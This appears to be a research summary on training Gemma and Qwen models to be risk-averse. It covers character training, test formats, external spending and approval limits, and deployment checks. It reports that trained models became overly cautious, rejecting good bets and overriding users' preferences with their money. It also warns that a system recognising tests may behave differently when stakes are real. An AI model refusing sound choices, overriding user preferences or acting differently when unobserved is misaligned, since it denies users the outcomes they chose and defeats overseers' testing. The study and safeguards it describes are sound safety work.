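Character training worked well on the Gemma models and poorly on the Qwen models, although all four could follow the constitution when it was in the prompt. The comparison also favours character training, because Dhoot and colleagues picked the best character from 12 attempts but made one attempt with each of the other methods. On Gemma-4-31B, the average character did considerably worse than tie training.

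Dhoot and colleagues trained further copies on unrelated or opposite characters to test whether the constitution's content mattered. On Gemma-4-12B, training on a character who looks after a small-town mineral museum raised the rate from 10% to 22%, and training on a risk-seeking character lowered it to 4%. So a little of the gain comes from the training process itself, and most of it comes from the description of risk. On all four models, describing what the agent is like ("I am risk-averse") worked better than giving it procedures to follow. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

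The Qwen models did much better when the format changed. Dhoot and colleagues hid the decision inside a longer task, asked the model to act through a software tool, replaced the numerical odds with words such as "likely", or had it divide a budget. On these tasks, the best Qwen characters made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the other training methods. The original menus included an instruction not to explain calculations, whereas the constitution includes an instruction to write them out. That conflict may have lowered the Qwen characters' scores on the menus. On the Gemma models, the other methods did at least as well as the character on the new formats.

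### What else the character changed

Some of Gemma-4-31B's apparent success came from excessive caution. Another set of questions offered a good gamble and a safer option that only an overly cautious agent would prefer. The untrained model chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 62% for the best character and 99% for tie training. On questions close to the point where a CARA agent should switch, the character was too cautious every time. A developer who looked only at the 91% would have chosen the character over tie training and ended up with a model that rejects many good bets.

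The training also made the models more cautious with users' money. Under the constitution, the agent should be risk-averse only with its own resources and should follow a user's preferences when acting for the user. But the best Gemma-4-12B character made the CARA choice with a user's money 57% of the time, up from 23% before training. On Gemma-4-31B, the rate rose only from 21% to 26%. Dhoot and colleagues treat transfer to a user's money as a measure of how widely the training generalises, but a high score could be a fault for a developer who wants an AI to be cautious only with its own resources.

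The models' general knowledge hardly changed, but all four also became more willing to choose a small reward now over a larger one later. This could make deferred payment more expensive. If a model discounted future rewards at a rate of 50% a year instead of 10%, Forethought's five-year promise would have to rise from about $633 to nearly $3,000.

These experiments offer some support for Forethought's argument, but they are not independent of it, since Thornley co-wrote the argument and both studies. The experiments used small or medium-sized models and imaginary payments, so they can't show how a capable AI would act if it had something real to gain.

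### Limits outside the model

Some actions are too dangerous to leave to a model's risk attitude. A limit set outside the model stops the system from taking them without approval, for example by capping its spending or requiring a person to confirm before it deletes data, sends a large payment or changes a patient's treatment. The limit works even if the model misjudges the odds or its training has failed, as long as the model cannot remove the limit.

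A limit should cover the total across all actions as well as each action. If it covers only single payments, an agent that can spend $1,000 without approval can spend $45,000 in 50 payments of $900. The developer should also decide what happens when the agent gets close to the limit. As in the survival bandit, an agent that bears no losses beyond a certain point has a reason to gamble near it.

An adjustable risk setting also needs limits, because anyone who can make a model more cautious can also make it less cautious. Liu and colleagues recommend that medical, legal and emergency services let users choose only from a tested range, record every setting, and add separate safety filters and human oversight.

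### Checking the attitude at the stakes of deployment

A developer can't test every decision at full scale, but can find out how far the attitude carries over before relying on it. These checks add to the earlier steps for measuring a language model's risk attitude:

1. Keep the largest gambles out of training. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. Test at several levels in between, because a model that chooses correctly 95% of the time at $1,000, 85% at $10,000 and 70% at $100,000 will probably do worse at $1 million.
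2. Include gambles that the system should accept. A model that always takes the safest option will pass a test that contains only bad bets.
3. Change the form of the decision. Give some of the odds in words, and have the system act through its real tools. Repeat the test without the prompt that describes the attitude.
4. Run enough tests for the number of decisions ahead. If a system makes no mistakes in 200 independent trials, its true error rate could still be about 1.5%, which would mean 15 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. It takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.1%.
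5. Start with small real decisions and raise the limits gradually.
6. Check for side effects such as impatience.

A system that can recognise a test may behave differently when the stakes are real, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. The developer should therefore keep requiring human approval for irreversible actions larger than any in the tests, even if the system has passed every test.
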